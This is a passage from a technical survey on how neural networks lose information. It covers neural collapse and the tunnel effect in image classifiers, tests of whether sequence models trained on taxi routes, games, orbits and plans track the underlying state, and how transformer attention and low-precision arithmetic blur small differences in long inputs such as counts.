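One proposed mechanism for the loss is *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images, the representations of each class draw together towards a single point. The class averages also move towards equal distances from one another. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure the contraction with

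NC1 = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the average covariance within a class, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages. † denotes a generalised inverse, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose two classes have averages at −1 and +1 on a single axis, so the variance between them is 1. If the variance within each class is 0.04, NC1 is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. NC1 reaches zero when all the images in a class have the same representation.

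If collapse removes the variation within a class, it also removes details that a new task might need. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) shows this tradeoff inside a single network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The later of two layers had an NC1 of 0.393, with 12.62% error on the original classes and an average error of 66.36% on eight other datasets. The earlier layer was less collapsed, with an NC1 of 2.175, and had 15.52% error on the original classes and an average error of 41.85% on the other datasets. As with the RegNet weights, the features that were better for the original task were worse for new ones. A difference in training recipes cannot explain this result, because both layers belong to the same network.

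### The tunnel effect

Collapse can begin well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe at every layer of several networks. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached at least 95% of the final accuracy. They call the layers up to that point the *extractor* and the rest the *tunnel*.

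Inside the tunnel, accuracy on the original classes barely changed, but the representations spanned fewer and fewer directions. Their *numerical rank*, the number of singular values of the covariance matrix that are at least a thousandth of the largest, fell to about the number of classes. Probe accuracy on ten new classes from CIFAR-100 fell with it. In most of the experiments, the last layer before the tunnel gave the best features for the new classes.

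The tunnel contributes to the network's accuracy, which dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values. Adding layers to a simple fully connected network lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor unchanged. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel, but training on more images of the same number of classes made little difference to its length.

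These experiments all used 32 × 32 pixel images. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 64 networks and 8,604 probes to test how far the results extend. They divided the penultimate layer's probe accuracy on new classes by the best layer's, so 100% means the later layers do no harm. This ratio averaged below 80% in 39 networks and 95% or more in only four.

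The number of training classes had the largest effect on this ratio. With the total fixed at 10,000 training images, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly reduced the tunnel effect. Training with randomly cropped and flipped images raised the average from 64% to 78%. Higher resolution also shortened the tunnel. In one 17-layer network, it ran from layer 9 to 16 with 32 × 32 images, but only from layer 13 to 16 with 224 × 224 images. Every network trained on CIFAR images had a tunnel, while most of the eight widely used ImageNet models had none, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had only a weak one. Harun and colleagues conclude that the tunnel shrinks as the training data become more diverse and can disappear.

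This makes the tunnel effect unlikely to explain most of the gap between the v1 and v2 weights, and suggests that the ten classes and tiny images in the CIFAR-10 sweep favoured strong compression. Without a tunnel, a network's last features transfer about as well as its earlier ones, but another set of weights for the same architecture could still transfer better at every layer.

### Detail that survives collapse

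A network can have a low NC1 and still retain the detail. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into five, largely without regard to meaning, so that aeroplanes and dogs shared a label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no training errors. Its representations had collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that corresponded to the original classes. These smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

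The researchers then recovered the ten classes without using the original labels. They reduced the representations to two dimensions, split each merged class into two groups with a clustering algorithm, and trained a linear probe to predict the groups from the full representations. The probe classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. However, the researchers had to specify that each merged class contained two groups, and they matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest score.

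NC1 compares the variation within classes with the distance between them, and even small variation can carry information. Suppose an encoder outputs 1.00 for grade 5 and 1.04 for grade 9. It has nearly collapsed the two grades, but a probe can still separate them if random variation is smaller than the 0.04 gap.

Networks trained on merged classes did not always keep the original classes separate. Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and their clarity depended on the learning rate and weight decay. Separation also depended on how similar the merged classes were. When a ResNet-18 was trained on the 20 official groupings of CIFAR-100, which put similar classes together, its representations mixed up crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles. Random groupings of the same classes left them much better separated. Aircraft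 variants resemble each other more than aeroplanes and dogs do, so the 93% result offers little reassurance for tasks that depend on fine differences.

### Studies that point the other way

In 13 of the 14 PyTorch pairs, the more accurate weights had the lower D_eff. By contrast, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) found that higher accuracy went with higher effective dimension across 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families. It measured effective dimension as the participation ratio of each classifier's final representations. Adjusted for the number of parameters, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was 0.67 on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images.

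The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Yadav computed a single ratio over images from all classes, whereas D_eff describes the spread within classes. If a network collapsed each of 1,000 equally common classes to a point, with all the points equally far apart, there would be no variation within any class, but the participation ratio of the whole set would be 999. A high overall ratio can therefore reflect separation between classes rather than variation within them. Yadav also compared different architectures, while Chou and colleagues compared two sets of weights for the same architecture.

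Yadav argues that the link between dimension and accuracy is causal, but his interventions are weak evidence. Adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy, but noise would probably do that whatever its effect on dimension. Keeping only the directions that held 95% of the variance changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points. This is consistent with the original task not needing the discarded directions, but a new task might need them.

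Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, disagree more directly about the sign. Under several assumptions, they prove that more spread-out features lead to a larger drop in accuracy when the data shift. Their measure of spread is based on the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. They also study a different outcome, the drop in accuracy from familiar to shifted data, while Chou and colleagues study probe accuracy on new classes. A network could have a small drop because it was mediocre on both kinds of data.

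One of their own experiments may show this problem. Restricting the features of 22 language models to 64 directions reduced the drop by 24%, but the models kept only 87.5% of their original accuracy. If the drop is accuracy on familiar data minus accuracy on shifted data, a model that scored 80% and 60% would end at about 70% and 55%, with a smaller gap but two lower scores.

In the broader survey, Bae and colleagues looked for statistics of the weights that predict the drop across 116 models of images, text, proteins and other data. They sorted the models into 15 groups of 5 to 16 by architecture and type of training. The best single statistic for all the models had an average absolute correlation of only 0.245, compared with 0.824 when they chose a statistic separately for each group. Choosing the best statistic for such small groups probably inflates the 0.824, and the number of parameters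 alone averaged 0.686 and did at least as well as the chosen statistic in six groups. A higher value of the same statistic went with a larger drop in some groups and a smaller drop in others, which is a reason not to apply a rule learned from convolutional networks to transformers. The rule based on D_eff and Ψ_eff also did badly on transformers.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Newer training recipes can also affect *out-of-distribution detection*, a network's ability to recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes. This is a different task from classifying new classes with a probe. A detector scores each image for familiarity, and researchers often report the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one.

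Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. Neither the architecture nor the training dataset could explain the differences, since both were the same throughout. Average detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, then declined slightly among the more accurate versions (rank correlation −0.08). The rise came mainly from adversarially trained networks, which had low accuracy and poor detection. Some popular detectors got much worse with newer recipes, while others hardly changed.

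Krumpl and colleagues report that several training recipes compress the feature space and leave more units inactive. These include MixUp, which blends training images, CutMix, which splices them, and a recipe they call TorchVision 2, which is probably related to the one behind many of the v2 weights in TorchVision, PyTorch's image library. The same recipes narrow the range of the highest class scores, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

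Detection is sometimes better at a more collapsed layer, however. In another version of the network that Harun, Gallardo and Kanan studied, detection error was 69% at the more collapsed layer and 91% at the less collapsed one. Tight clusters may leave more empty space between the known classes, which would make unfamiliar images easier to detect. The more collapsed layer was still much worse for transfer, with an average error of 84% compared with 57%.

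## Sequence models that predict the next step without tracking the state

When ImageNet puts two images in the same class, training gives a network little reason to distinguish them. Training a model to predict the next item in a sequence can cause a similar problem. If two situations allow the same next step, a model can treat them as one and still predict a legal step in both, even though different sequences may follow later. Researchers have looked for this fault in models trained on taxi routes, board games, planetary orbits and plans, where they know the rules behind the data.

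### States and legal continuations

A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with a finite set of states. It reads a sequence of symbols and moves to a new state after each one, according to a fixed rule. An illegal symbol sends it to a reject state that it cannot leave. On a street map, the states are intersections and the symbols are directions, such as north or east. The route a taxi took to an intersection doesn't affect which directions are legal from then on.

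A model that tracks the state must treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state and distinguish them if they lead to different states.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these requirements into measurements in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the legal next steps after every history. A model whose predictions are only almost always right may have recovered far less. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but with 1,000 rows it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

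### Two measures from one theorem

Suppose two parallel streets, North Street and South Street, run from west to east, and four cross streets join them. Number the intersections on South Street 1 to 4 from the west. A taxi can go north, east or west from both 2 and 3. From 2 it can go east twice, but from 3 it can go east only once, because the street ends at 4.

Suppose a model tracks only which of the two streets the taxi is on. It gives a probability of 0.4 to crossing to the other street and 0.3 each to going east and west. Its top choice is legal at every intersection, so it scores 100% on a test of next directions. But it does not distinguish 2 from 3, and it allows "east, east" from both.

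The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that any two states in an automaton with no duplicate states have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest such continuations the *boundary* between the states. A sequence is on the boundary between q₁ and q₂ if it is legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and everything before its last step is legal from both. "East, east" is on the boundary between states 2 and 3, and a test of single steps cannot find it.

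A model has a boundary of its own. Let M(s) be the continuations that the model accepts after a history s, meaning that every step has a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. Let L(q) be the continuations that are legal from state q. If B is the true boundary between two states and B′ is the model's boundary between two histories that lead to them, then

recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

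precision = |B′ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B′|

where |·| counts sequences and \ means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The *distinction* test compares histories that lead to different states and reports precision and recall. For intersections 2 and 3, the model above has a recall of 0. The *compression* test compares two histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The same model gets a perfect compression score because it retains only the street. A model that memorised routes could have the opposite fault. For example, a taxi can get from intersection 1 to 2 by going east, or by going north, east and south. If the model allowed "east, east" after only one of these routes,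 it would fail the compression test.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and they based the routes on the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The three training sets contained shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each sequence listed the origin, the destination and the directions in between. The model trained on the first set had 89.3 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

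For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The table also includes two established tests, which check whether the model's top choice of direction is legal and whether a linear probe on the last layer can identify the current intersection.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Next direction legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
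|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, as no model was perfect. The random-walk model nearly always distinguished different states, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place differently. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers looked only one step ahead, so these errors appear only in longer continuations.

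A compression score of 0.50 can result from infrequent disagreements, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of causing one, about half the pairs would fail. The scores also depend on the 1% probability threshold. A model trained on shortest paths can reasonably give a legal but roundabout direction a probability below that, so its low scores partly reflect which routes were common in training.

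The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed above other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors.

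### Detours

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In the published experiment, the researchers overrode the model's chosen direction with a given probability at each step, rather than closing streets. They always left a valid route to the destination. In the harsher version, they substituted the legal direction that the model ranked lowest.

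With 1% of directions overridden in this way, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% it fell to 6%. The average training route for this model had about 38 directions, so at 1% roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk model was far more robust. Its routes were all valid with 10% of directions overridden, 93% were valid with half overridden, and 51% were valid with three quarters overridden.

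Unlike CLIP on sketches, the two shortest-path models were not robust even to a mild shift, so a simple test on shifted data would have revealed their failure. The evidence also differs from the evidence on CLIP, because compression, distinction and the reconstructed map all come from the model's outputs. They cannot show whether the representation merges two intersections or separates them but the model uses it incorrectly.

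### Inside the taxi models

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same models and reached a different conclusion, that the model trained on random walks has an accurate map and uses it to choose moves. They averaged this model's activations at each intersection and used the nearest average to locate the taxi on new rides. This identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to indicate a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model then chose the correct move from the new position in more than half the trials.

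The model makes mistakes because it loses track of its position on that map. The activation patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, with 90% of their variance in 244 of the layer's 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the model may choose a direction that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens most often on long rides that are still far from their destination. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides and 5.4% on the test rides, but 57.4% of the failures.

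Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the correct shared intersection could be read from the activations after both histories. Moving the destination farther away reduced the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, while the position stayed readable in 99.8% of cases. The low score therefore came mainly from difficulties later in the ride, not from different representations of the same place. But strengthening the signal for the true position raised the model's overall compression score only from 0.524 to 0.691, so weak position signals may not be the whole explanation.

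The evidence for the original diagnosis is much stronger for the two models trained on shortest paths. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the 90% standard, although the earlier probe averaged above 90% accuracy for both models. Busy intersections may have dominated that average, but the difference could also come from the different layers and methods used in the two studies.

In the random-walk model, intersections with the same legal directions tended to have similar patterns. For 91% of intersections, the pattern was closest to the average for that group. Intersections 2 and 3 in the small grid would probably lie close together in such a model. Confusing them would not cause an immediate error, and the model could use its record of recent positions to correct the confusion before it affected a prediction.

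Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that ordinary training does not inherently push a transformer to summarise the past in a single vector, because it can look back at any earlier item. Their method trains the transformer to predict the next item, and also so that a small second network can predict its next hidden vector from the current one and the next item. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the hidden vector contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller random-walk models, this method raised a probe's accuracy from 81.9% to 94.8% at finding where streets lead. The gains in behaviour were small. Compression rose from 0.523 to 0.556, and detour success rose from 77.5% to 78.5%.

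### Othello and seating puzzles

Training data also mattered in Othello, a two-player board game. Vafa and colleagues compared a model trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. Established tests rated the two similarly, but the championship model had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, versus 0.98 and 1.00 for the synthetic model. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the synthetic model completed 97%. Championship players avoid many legal moves, so their games show less about which moves the rules allow.

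The researchers also gave large language models a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the clues so far. In this version of the compression test, a model saw two sets of clues with the same meaning and judged five further statements after each. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's compression score would mean that it gave different answers to about 27% of the statements, which is too many to blame on a strict scoring rule.

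### Learning a new task from a few examples

The compression and distinction tests examine a model on the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses the state when it learns a new task. Its *inductive-bias probe* is a set of small training tasks, rather than a linear probe. In the taxi example, one could colour each intersection red or blue at random, train the model to predict the colour of the intersection where a route ends using a few routes, and then have it predict the colours for other routes. A model that relies on position should give the same colour to any two routes that end at the same intersection.

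The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on 100 such datasets, each with 100 examples. If m(x) is a copy's prediction for input x and φ(x) is the true state, the two scores are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

averaged over the datasets and rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. R-IB is high if the model respects the state, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes states. They correspond roughly to compression and distinction.

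In Othello, five types of network chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. Its D-IB was only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. A model fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on these measures, at least as high as the trained one, but it was much worse at learning real properties of the board. After fine-tuning, it judged which player had more pieces with 75.4% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the trained transformer. Among the five trained networks, those with better scores tended to learn such properties better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but five networks are too few to be sure of the pattern.

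### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on simple functions of the true state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The copies often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones.

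They then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which follows F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger version of the experiment, they applied *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned a different formula for each sample, including one in which force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true state produced Newton's law every time, so the task was solvable.

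*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the model received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, a linear probe on these vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, so positions had lost resolution at the model's input, although later layers may have recovered some of it.

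Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them more stable. When the network could use 100 previous positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer history made better long-range predictions.

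A network that does not represent force may therefore track the orbit in another valid way. In this simplified set-up, force also depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input, so a lower probe score for force does not mean the information is lost.

### Chess games against a hostile opponent

The compression and distinction tests depend on a threshold for deciding which moves a model accepts. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by testing whether an opponent can force a chess model into an illegal move. They call a model *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history. Their strongest attacker always plays the legal move that maximizes the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply.

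They trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters on six collections of games. In ordinary tests, models trained on the larger collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 models was sound. The model trained on 10 million random games by standard next-item prediction made an illegal move in 17% of games when it chose the moves for both sides, and in 97% of games against the attacker.

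A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer, as the attacker succeeded in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the training data. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, the success rate rose to 86%. As in the Othello result, models trained on human play were fragile outside it, but training on random games did not produce a sound chess model either.

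Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer. They used an attacker that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. In the models trained on large collections, at least 80% of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so the activations contained enough information to rule out most of these moves, but the models did not use it. The researchers conclude that the probe's board has little causal effect on the choice of move. Their evidence is less direct than the edits that changed the taxi model's moves.

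### Planners whose probes and outputs disagree

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) compared internal and output-based measures on the same models in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, to write complete plans. One of their two domains was Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks one at a time. The training plans were near-optimal solutions, random walks, or random walks that never returned to an earlier position.

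For each plan, the researchers stopped at a random step and listed every possible next action. The output-based test counted how often the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The researchers also tested whether a linear probe could separate the same valid and invalid actions using the model's activations.

| Training plans | Valid plans, 3–5 blocks | All valid actions ranked first | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
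|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Near-optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The probes were nearly perfect for all three kinds of training, so the output-based scores of 36% and 9% do not mean that the models had lost the distinction between valid and invalid actions. A model trained on near-optimal plans learns to give almost all the probability to one good action, which leaves the ranking of the other actions nearly arbitrary.

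The output-based score also predicted performance on larger problems poorly. The model with the highest score solved no problems with six or more blocks, perhaps because its short, repetitive training plans were least like the new problems. The probes still worked on these larger problems, so their accuracy did not predict the failure either. On the original problems, they did reveal a weakness in the models trained on random walks. Probe accuracy was perfect for whether the arm was empty, but poor for which block was on which. Stacking depends on that relation, and the models had either lost some of the information about it or stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read.

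### Whether larger models track the state

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. A frontier language model trains on far more text and can write out intermediate steps, so the taxi and chess results are limited evidence about such models. But size alone does not remove the problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter taxi model trained on noisy shortest paths did no better on compression than the much smaller one trained on exact shortest paths, and GPT-4 was inconsistent on puzzles it could solve.

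Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the gravitational force at ten of them, but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor. A model that can apply Newton's law when asked could still fail this test by not recognising that the numbers were forces. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use the hidden layout behind a random walk. Many did much better than open-weight models, but none solved the task completely.

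Other results are more favourable. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 became much less accurate after two updates to a situation, while GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed fairly accurate after more updates, especially when they reasoned in words. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that some models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow people and objects through a story, and that large enough models do so more accurately than people.

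Stories may be an easier test of state tracking than programs, so a model could follow every character in a novel and still lose track of a variable in a long program. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by difficulty and tests models on sequences of up to 64,000 state changes. It concludes that many tasks with real source code need more state tracking than current language models can do.

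## Language models that lose small differences in long inputs

The taxi and chess models failed partly because little in their training data required them to distinguish certain situations. A language model can also lose a distinction because of how its layers combine information and how many digits its arithmetic keeps. If two long inputs differ by only one digit or one extra repetition, the vectors the model uses to produce its answers can become almost equal, and rounding can then erase the remaining difference.

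### How an average dilutes one token

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Information passes between tokens through *attention*. To update one token's vector, the model gives a score s to that token and to each token before it, and turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Each additional token increases the sum in the denominator. Suppose one token scores 5 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. It gets 60% of the weight in an input of 100 tokens, 13% in an input of 1,000 and 1.5% in an input of 10,000.

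In the simplest case, all the weights are equal. The mean of n values that are all 1 except for a final 0 is 1 − 1/n. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so the values it can store just below 1 are 1/256 apart. At n = 512, the mean is exactly halfway between 255/256 and 1, and is rounded to 1 under the usual rule. From that length on, the final 0 has no effect on the stored mean. With 32-bit numbers, this would not happen until n reached about 33.5 million.

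The encoding also matters, because rounding is most harmful when a small difference is added to a large shared value. If the network represented the final digit as 1 and the others as 0, the mean would be 1/n, which bfloat16 can store because its values are much closer together near zero.

### The collapse theorem

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a related result for full transformers. Take an input of n tokens, and a second input that is identical except that it repeats the last token once more. Let v and v* be the last token's final-layer vectors for the two inputs. For any ε > 0, however small,

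‖v − v*‖ < ε

once n is large enough. The theorem assumes that the tokens' vectors stay within fixed bounds and that the influence of position information fades to zero with distance.

The theorem requires the last token to be a repeat because a transformer adds each token's own vector to the attention average. Inputs ending in 0 and 1 can therefore have different representations even if their averages round to the same number. So the theorem does not cover the toy case above, but it does apply to counting. Suppose ten instruction tokens with value 0 come before n ones, and all the attention weights are equal. The mean is n/(n + 10), and adding another 1 raises it by only 10/((n + 10)(n + 11)). In bfloat16, 44 and 45 are the first consecutive counts whose means round to the same number.

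The theorem does not give the length at which a particular trained model will fail. Its assumption about position may also not hold for rotary encoding, a common way of representing position, because, as Barbero and colleagues acknowledge, the influence of distant tokens does not always fade under that method. But in their simulations with an untrained layer, the vectors converged under all four treatments of position they tried.

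The theorem shows that the distance between the two vectors approaches zero, but not that it ever reaches zero in exact arithmetic. It is therefore compatible with a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors under standard training. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, sampled from sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and code, and found no collisions. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. But the theorem's inputs are long runs of repeats that differ only by one more repeat at the end. Two randomly sampled passages are very unlikely to form such a pair, so the search provides little evidence about those inputs.

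### Measurements on Gemma and Gemini

Barbero and colleagues measured the convergence in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. They asked it how many ones were in a sequence and compared the final-layer vectors for n ones and n + 1 ones. They took the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two vectors and averaged it over the model's attention heads. At around 50 ones, this average was close to machine precision, the limit of what the number format can resolve. The vectors for sequences of random digits converged more slowly.

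As a remedy, they tested putting a comma after every third digit. When they asked Gemma to copy a long string of ones, the commas kept the vectors well apart. They report the effect on the vectors but not on the accuracy of the copies.

They also tested the answers of Gemini 1.5, one of Google's leading models at the time. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a single 0, it began to answer "1" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and it was asked for the first digit. A hint that the answer was not necessarily 1 also helped a lot, which makes it doubtful that rounding had erased the 0. Each token has its own vector, much as each image patch does in CLIP, and the hint may have led the model to give the 0 more weight.

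In the counting tests, Gemini's errors grew quickly with length, and it often answered "100" for sequences of about 100 items or more. Collapse could make a model confuse 120 with 121. But answering with a round 100 when the count is 150 looks more like a learned guess than an effect of collapse, because sequences of those lengths should be easier to tell apart.

Barbero and colleagues attribute Gemini's difficulty with the last digit to *over-squashing*, the loss of information as many signals pass through a bottleneck. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a two-layer network with five tokens, information from the first token can reach the last position by five routes, one through each position in the middle layer, while information from the fifth token has only one route. They derived an upper bound on how strongly each input token can affect the final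 vector by adding up the attention weights along all its routes. They simplified the calculation by treating those weights as independent of the input. Because an upper bound can prove only that a token has little influence, this explanation for the first digit's advantage is plausible but unproven.

### Why ordinary scores miss the problem

Ordinary text rarely contains hundreds of identical tokens, and the next word rarely depends on exactly how many there are, so errors on such inputs barely change an average score. A counting test can also be too short to reveal the limit. On lists of up to 20 items, *The Position Curse* (2026) found 96% accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 100% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Barbero and colleagues report neither benchmark accuracy nor robustness to shifted data for the models they tested, so their study shows a failure on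 chosen inputs but does not show that the same models scored well.

The theorem's limit, unlike CLIP's insensitivity to direction, does not depend on what the training data reward. Training on counting might help a transformer count further, but with finite-precision arithmetic, any fixed set of weights that meets the theorem's conditions will still fail at some input length.

Changes to the number format or to attention address this limit directly. Barbero and colleagues recommend sliding-window attention, as in Gemma 2, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of nearby tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the exponential weighting with a rule that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. If only a few tokens receive any weight, their shares need not shrink as the input grows. This should help a model find a single important digit, but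 counting still requires combining information from every item.

### Counting in newer models

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how well 205 models count the items in sequences such as "a, a, a". They define a model's *counting capacity* as the length up to which it usually gives the exact count. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.4 reached 208. Across models grouped by release year, median capacity rose 1.6-fold while the median maximum input length rose about 80-fold. Capacity correlated only weakly with benchmark scores for expert knowledge (0.24 on Humanity's Last Exam) and software engineering (0.31 on SWE-bench Verified), so a high score on either is weak evidence of how far a model can count.

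The separator between items had a large effect, as these examples show.

| Model | Capacity with commas | With spaces | With section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 11 | 17 |

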